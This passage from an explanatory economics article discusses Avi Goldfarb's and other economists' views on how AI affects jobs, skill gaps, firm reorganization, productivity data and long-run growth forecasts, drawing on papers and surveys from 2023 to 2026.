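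Goldfarb replied that machines take over tasks, not skills, and that doctors freed from diagnosis would spend more time with patients. But he accepted that doctors might not be the best people for that work and suggested that a new kind of medical professional could do it. His argument therefore holds better for patients than for doctors. It also means that the job changes, whereas the four-task example keeps it fixed. In the 2026 paper *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans examines how technology moves the boundaries between jobs. Automation can split a job in two when the machine has standardized interfaces, and can widen it when the person running the machine needs to know the context.

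Workers may also need to keep doing a task that a machine could do. The working paper *Workflows and Automation* assumes that doing one task can make people better at related ones. A lawyer who no longer reads the documents, for example, may become worse at planning the case. When this effect is strong, automating the first few tasks adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them for practice.

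Even if the worker does become more productive, her colleagues may lose their jobs. When output per worker quadruples, the firm still needs all its staff only if customers buy four times as much. If they buy the same amount as before, it needs only a quarter of its staff. Imas explains that employment tends to grow when a fall in price raises sales more than proportionally, and to shrink otherwise.

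The mechanism also disappears if the machine can do everything, which is more likely in a job with few tasks. A firm that spends $10 million automating one task out of twenty still has to pay someone for the other nineteen, but if it automates the only remaining task, it saves the whole salary. Imas therefore worries more about the roughly three million truck drivers in the United States than about management consultants, although consultants score higher on measures of exposure to AI. Economists still mostly have to guess which jobs resemble the four-task example. Goldfarb said they lacked good data on how much tasks within a job depend on each other, partly because they had been using models in which one task substitutes for another.

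### Genius on demand

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has predicted AI that amounts to a "country of geniuses in a data center". In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) ask how such a system would affect knowledge workers. They distinguish routine workers, who apply existing knowledge, from geniuses, who can work out new answers. Their examples of routine workers include paralegals, medical residents making standard diagnoses, and programmers implementing known algorithms.

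In the model, questions lie along a line, each at a distance *d* from a single known answer in the middle. A routine worker's reply is worth 1 − *d*/*q*, where *q* is the distance at which guessing from existing knowledge becomes useless. A human genius can answer any question, but the effort grows with the square of the distance, so the reply is worth 1 − η*d*². An AI genius works the same way, with a higher η if it is less efficient than the human.

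Suppose *q* is 0.4, and η is 2 for the human genius and 4 for the AI. At a distance of 0.2, the routine worker's reply is worth 0.5, the AI's 0.84 and the human genius's 0.92. At a distance of 0.5, the far end of the line, the routine worker offers nothing, the AI's reply is worth zero and the human genius's is worth 0.5. Human geniuses are scarce, so managers should send them the most distant questions.

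At first, managers leave routine workers where they are, and AI answers questions that nobody was answering or that human geniuses can now leave to it. In the long run, managers reassign everyone, and AI replaces routine workers completely if its η is no higher than 1/*q*², which is 6.25 in this example. The AI could be three times less efficient than the human genius and still take all the routine work. According to the abstract, complete displacement may happen if AI approaches the efficiency of human geniuses, but under the paper's assumptions AI doesn't have to get that close.

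This is almost the reverse of the taxi story, in which software did the expert's task and left an ordinary one that many people could do. Here the software answers the whole question, and the ordinary worker has nothing to add.

The result is less certain than the algebra suggests, because the model has an unlimited supply of AI and no separate charge for using it. At a distance of 0.01, the AI's reply is worth only about 0.025 more than the routine worker's, so even a small charge could keep people in the easiest work. The model also fixes the number of human geniuses, although specialists start out as residents and need somewhere to learn. Agrawal and colleagues say that treating AI as an independent worker may miss its most promising use, working alongside people.

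### Evidence on pay, skill gaps and first jobs

The best-known evidence that AI narrows skill gaps comes from a call center. In "Generative AI at Work" (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies during customer chats. The company introduced it in stages, so they could compare agents who already had the assistant with agents still waiting for it. Agents who had it resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. The gain was 34% for new and less skilled agents, and close to zero for the most experienced.

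Goldfarb told the San Francisco Fed that workplace studies had generally found this pattern, but he called the overall effect on inequality "a big open question". The pattern may change as the tools improve. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) models people who use a tool only if it is better than they are at a task. A moderately good tool therefore helps novices and doesn't affect experts. Once the tool is better than everyone at the task, experts use it too, and the gap between them and novices depends on how well each group does the tasks the tool can't do. Automation can therefore narrow inequality at one level of capability and widen it at another.

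A study inside one company also provides little evidence about who gets hired or what an occupation pays. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks, two occupations in which computers took over routine tasks. The work left to accounting clerks needed more expertise, so their wages rose while their numbers fell. The work left to inventory clerks needed less, and the job became easier to enter but worse paid, as taxi driving did later. Autor and Thompson explain the difference by whether automation removes the expert or the inexpert part of a job. This fits Goldfarb's argument that a simple count of automated tasks is not very informative, but it also means that opening a job to more people can lower the wage that made it attractive.

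Evidence on young workers is less encouraging. In August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford released "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", which used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They found that since the spread of generative AI, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, even after controlling for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of software developers that age was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew.

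This is consistent with the call-center result. If AI makes a new agent as productive as an experienced one, and the number of customer complaints stays the same, the company needs fewer new agents. But the Stanford researchers did not assign AI to firms at random, so something else affecting junior staff in exposed occupations could explain part of the fall.

They also found that the decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate work, and did not appear where people mostly used it to augment their own work. Brynjolfsson's distinction therefore seems to help predict which young workers lose out, even if AI that automates one worker's job can augment another's. Goldfarb would look for the gains in other occupations, among people like the nurse or the small-business owner. A comparison of exposed with less exposed jobs is not designed to find those gains.

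## How fast AI will change firms and the economy

How soon workers gain or lose depends on how quickly firms change, and Goldfarb expects firms to change far more slowly than the models improve. The speed of generative AI had surprised him. In his 2023 interview with UX Magazine, he was "pretty confident" that change would reach most industries, but he couldn't say whether it would take one year, five years or fifty.

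That uncertainty made him wary of telling established companies to disrupt themselves. A company could spend 10% of its revenue preparing for a change that was decades away. Even if it got the timing right, it could afford only one or two bets, while its competitors and the whole venture capital industry were placing others. Goldfarb thought it might even be rational for such a company to take its profits while it could and try to buy its way out of trouble later.

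### Faster AI, ordinary growth

In 2024, Goldfarb said in Rotman Insights Hub's *Artificial intelligence will change how we work. Is your workforce ready?* that AI had, if anything, been an expense for most companies. They were doing what they had always done slightly better, and the improvement did not cover the cost of data and training.

In June 2025 Goldfarb told the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that adoption was "still early". Hundreds of millions of people were using AI tools, but he thought there probably wasn't much meaningful use yet, the kind that changes how a business works. He was "quite confident" that AI would transform many parts of the economy within thirty years, but within two years he expected this only in some places, and probably not where the potential was greatest. Technology and finance were ready because they were already digital. Health care and education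 had more to gain, since their productivity had barely grown for decades, but whatever had held them back would also slow their adoption of AI.

In May 2026 the hosts of Justified Posteriors asked Goldfarb to forecast how capable AI would be by 2030 and, separately, how fast the economy would be growing by 2050. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) had asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with a proven record and the general public the same questions in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Their three scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not firms use it. The growth forecasts in the last column come from the same survey, as reported in Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

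| AI by 2030 | Freelance software work it can do | Economists' odds | Goldfarb's odds | Economists' forecast of annual growth by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the jobs that take a person a day | 39% | 5–10% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | Almost all jobs that take a person five days | 47% | half of the rest | 2.8% |
| Rapid | Everything, better than any freelancer | 14% | half of the rest | 3.5% |

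Goldfarb, who had not read the survey, at first gave the slow scenario no chance and then corrected himself. He doubted the predictions about robots but thought the five-day coding tasks were very likely. Yet he expected GDP to grow by only 2 to 3% a year, close to the economists' median forecast of 2.5%.

Weighting the economists' growth forecasts by their own odds gives an average of about 2.6% a year. Using Goldfarb's odds instead gives slightly over 3%, just above the top of his range. This rough calculation suggests that he expects much better AI than the typical economist does, but slightly less growth from any given level of it. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about what powerful AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

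### What holds firms back

Goldfarb's main precedent is electricity. Thomas Edison patented his light bulb in 1880, but it took until the 1920s for half of factories to have electric power. A steam engine drove a factory's machines through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. Goldfarb cited a 1983 paper by Warren Devine Jr., who showed that electricity did little for factory productivity while owners treated it as a cheaper source of power. Its real advantage was that it could deliver power anywhere, and once owners understood this, they could arrange the machines to suit the work. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) quotes the economic historian Paul David, who called the electric factory "a long-delayed and far from automatic business".

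The comparison with factory electrification may overstate how long AI will take to change firms. A factory owner had to buy motors and often put up a new building, whereas an office worker can start using a chatbot in a minute. The comparison is closer for the later stage, when people have to find a better way to organize the work and then persuade each other to adopt it.

Goldfarb's example of that difficulty is home insurance. Insurers make money by pricing risk, so the underwriters who set the prices tend to hold the power. With sensors and satellite images, an insurer can now predict specific hazards, such as an electrical fire in one house and a leaking pipe in another. It could then put a sensor on the pipe, shut off the water at the first sign of a leak and send a plumber. That would reduce the risk as well as price it, and customers mostly want peace of mind. But the insurer would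 have to change how its customers behave, which is closer to marketing than to underwriting. Underwriters might resist losing power, and the company's marketers may not be good enough for the job. A startup could avoid the internal fight, but it would still have to win customers' trust while established insurers lobbied regulators against it.

In health care, Goldfarb thought regulation and people's comfort with the technology were bigger obstacles than the technology itself. One example is the AI scribe, which listens to an appointment and fills in the patient's record so that the doctor can look at the patient instead of a screen. Somebody has to decide who may see a record of everything the patient said. If the software also suggests a diagnosis, it needs further approval. A hospital might also prefer a summary to a full transcript, because one wrong word could end up in a lawsuit. Financial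 advisers have a similar problem, since their rules were written on the assumption that notes of a client call are a summary. Goldfarb considered much of the caution in medicine reasonable.

Regulation may also help explain why driving and radiology, which Goldfarb had expected AI to disrupt first, have changed more slowly than writing and coding. He admitted the mistake on Justified Posteriors, adding that he had driven himself to work that day partly because Canadian law required it. A mistake in driving or radiology can kill someone, and AI needs official approval to do either, whereas anyone with an internet connection can ask it for a paragraph or a program, though this pattern is much easier to see in hindsight. Self-driving software also took years to become good enough, so he had misjudged the technology as well as its adoption.

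### Has the payoff begun?

Brynjolfsson agrees that firms have to reorganize first, but he thinks the results are starting to appear. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported Brynjolfsson's view that US productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering the "harvest phase" of a J-curve.

Brynjolfsson developed the J-curve with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson to explain why a major technology can seem to lower productivity before raising it. Suppose a firm takes 5 of its 100 workers off production for a year to redesign how it operates. Its measured productivity falls by about 5%, because the accounts include those workers' wages but not the value of the new design. If all 100 workers then produce 10% more than at the start, the accounts count the whole gain as higher productivity, although part of it is a return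 on that year's investment.

Syverson (2026) is less sure that the upswing has come. US output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. If the faster growth continued for a decade, GDP per person would be 7% higher than otherwise. But the acceleration began before ChatGPT, when investment in AI was still small, and it coincided with a rise in new businesses and job changes during the pandemic. AI may have started contributing since then.

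Syverson also found that productivity had picked up more in sectors that used more AI, but the relationship was weak enough to be chance. Much of the weakness came from retail, which uses little AI but improved a great deal. Without retail the correlation more than doubles, though he admitted that dropping an inconvenient sector is risky. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, similarly found faster growth in industries that had adopted more AI, but adoption explained little of the overall shift.

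In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, the Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence available by about mid-2026. They judged AI's effect on national productivity to be small so far, and attributed most of the recent pickup to causes that predate generative AI. But they thought large and lasting productivity gains were likely, and they cited OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about how fluids flow.

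Some economists see more evidence of AI's effect in the same numbers. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the data, and he now sees signs of AI in the national figures. Brynjolfsson himself acknowledges that productivity data are noisy and that it takes several quarters to confirm a trend, according to The Decoder. For now, the timing of the acceleration seriously weakens the claim that AI caused most of it, but does much less to weaken the claim that AI is adding to it.

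### More code, fewer releases

Surveys differ widely on how many firms use AI. In "Firm Data on AI", a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, 69% of businesses reported using AI, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy*, uses Census Bureau data to put the share of US firms at about 18% at the end of 2025. Most firms are small, and small firms have been slower to invest in AI, which probably explains part of the difference.

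Neither figure measures how much firms use AI. Executives who use it spend an average of 1.5 hours a week on it, according to notes from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026) on a talk by Nick Bloom, one of the economists behind the four-country survey. Firms reported that AI had little effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years, but expected it to double productivity growth over the next three. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes use at work as "widespread but shallow", which is close to Goldfarb's distinction between use and meaningful use.

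Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked 748 senior finance executives how AI had changed their firms. On average, the executives said it had raised labor productivity by 1.8% in 2025. When the researchers instead calculated the gain from the changes in revenue and staff that the executives attributed to AI, it was only about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services, and about 0.4% in low-skill services, manufacturing and construction. The researchers think revenue will catch up later, as Goldfarb's account would suggest. But executives may also overrate a tool they have paid for, and one year of data isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

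Other answers in the survey support him only in part. The gains were linked most closely to developing new products and reaching customers, where Goldfarb has long said the big opportunities lie, and less closely to cutting costs. The median firm planned to spend just $35,000 on AI in 2026, which looks more like buying tools than redesigning a business. But 42% of the firms that had not invested said the technology was too immature, which was the most common reason. Untrained staff came second at 36%. Many managers were waiting for better AI, so faster technical progress could shorten the delay for them.

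Software development provides the clearest evidence of a bottleneck. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* compares AI use and output among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. With the most autonomous tools, saved code changes rose by 180%, projects by 50%, and releases by only 30%. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found one reason in data from 718 firms. After the firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

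Speeding up code writing created a queue at code review, and Goldfarb says point solutions disappoint in this way. This happened in a highly digital industry with fewer of the regulatory barriers he describes in medicine. The bottleneck may not last for decades, though. If AI becomes good enough to both write and review code, the queue could disappear without much reorganization.

### Much less growth, or much more

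Acemoglu expects far smaller economic gains from AI than Goldfarb does. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, quotes his 2024 conclusion that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains". He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (output relative to labor, capital and other inputs combined) by at most 0.66% over ten years. According to Karger and colleagues, he thought most tasks exposed to AI were worth little, could not yet be automated reliably, or both.

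Acemoglu's estimate depends heavily on his inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and reached a very different result, according to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) estimates a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years by multiplying the share of tasks AI can automate (19.9%), the average gain on those tasks (175.1%) and labor's share of costs (57%). With the same two shares, Acemoglu's estimate would mean an average gain of only about 6% on those tasks.

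The 20% figure is probably too high under the paper's own assumptions. Work done 2.75 times as fast takes 64% less time. If the mix of tasks stays fixed, as the paper assumes, the saving is 19.9% × 64% × 57%, or about 7% of costs. That is still about ten times Acemoglu's estimate. The national data so far support his estimate, but AI can now reliably do much more than it could in 2024. His method also adds up savings on existing tasks, so it would largely miss a new kind of business such as Uber.

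At the other extreme, Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, collect predictions from AI insiders. Amodei has suggested growth of 10 to 15% a year, the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner 30% or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas an economy that doubles within a year. Such forecasts rest on standard theory. Normally, each additional machine adds less to output than the last because there are only so many workers to use the machines. If machines can do the workers' jobs, that limit disappears. If they do research too, they can keep inventing better machines.

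Goldfarb answered that there are many bottlenecks. Asked to name the biggest, he replied, "we'll find out", but he explained why even very capable robots might not raise GDP much. If they made medicine very cheap, people would spend less of their income on it, as has happened with food, and the slow parts of the economy would make up more of the total. Fradkin objected that people would value a cure for cancer enormously, so GDP should rise a lot if prices are properly adjusted. Goldfarb replied that statisticians had never properly counted antibiotics or flush toilets either. So even if growth is only 2 to 3%, as he forecasts, people could become much better off than the growth figures suggest.

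A simple calculation shows how much bottlenecks would have to limit growth for Goldfarb's forecast to hold. Suppose people want the products of human and machine work in fixed proportions, and the machines' share becomes free. If machines take over half of all work, everyone can move to the other half, and output can double. Spread over 25 years, that adds 2.8% a year to growth. If machines take over 90%, output can rise tenfold, adding 9.6% a year, and at 100% labor no longer limits output. Goldfarb's forecast allows roughly an extra 1% a year, which corresponds to automating only 22% of work. That is hard to reconcile with the rapid scenario, to which he gave nearly even odds, unless firms take decades to adopt what the machines can already do. Goldfarb added that growth might have fallen towards zero without new innovation, in which case AI would be contributing more than 1%.

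Moll and Imas accept the theory of explosive growth but doubt that its conditions will all hold in the next 10 to 15 years. For example, automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending heavily on what machines produce. They consider annual growth of 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline, which would roughly double the economy in 15 years. AI experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected 5.3% by 2050 if progress is rapid. Goldfarb's forecast is therefore low even compared with those of people who reject the most dramatic predictions.

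### What would count against him

A forecast of one to fifty years excludes very little. Goldfarb's June 2025 prediction is easier to test because it covers the two years to June 2027. If AI has transformed hospitals or schools by then, he will have overestimated the barriers he considers most important. Several years of US growth above 4% would count against his view of the whole economy. The Federal Reserve (2026) published a note in July on how to tell whether AI's effects are still concentrated in investment or have begun to transform productivity and the labor market.

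Weak growth would be harder to count as evidence against Goldfarb, because Syverson says the J-curve can hide a technology's benefits for well over a decade. Weak growth in 2030 would fit both slow reorganization and Acemoglu's view that there is little to gain. Comparing firms would better distinguish the two explanations. If companies that merely added AI tools did as well as similar companies that had redesigned their work around AI, Goldfarb would be wrong about why the gains take so long. If the redesigned companies still saw no benefit after several years, the comparison with electricity would fail.
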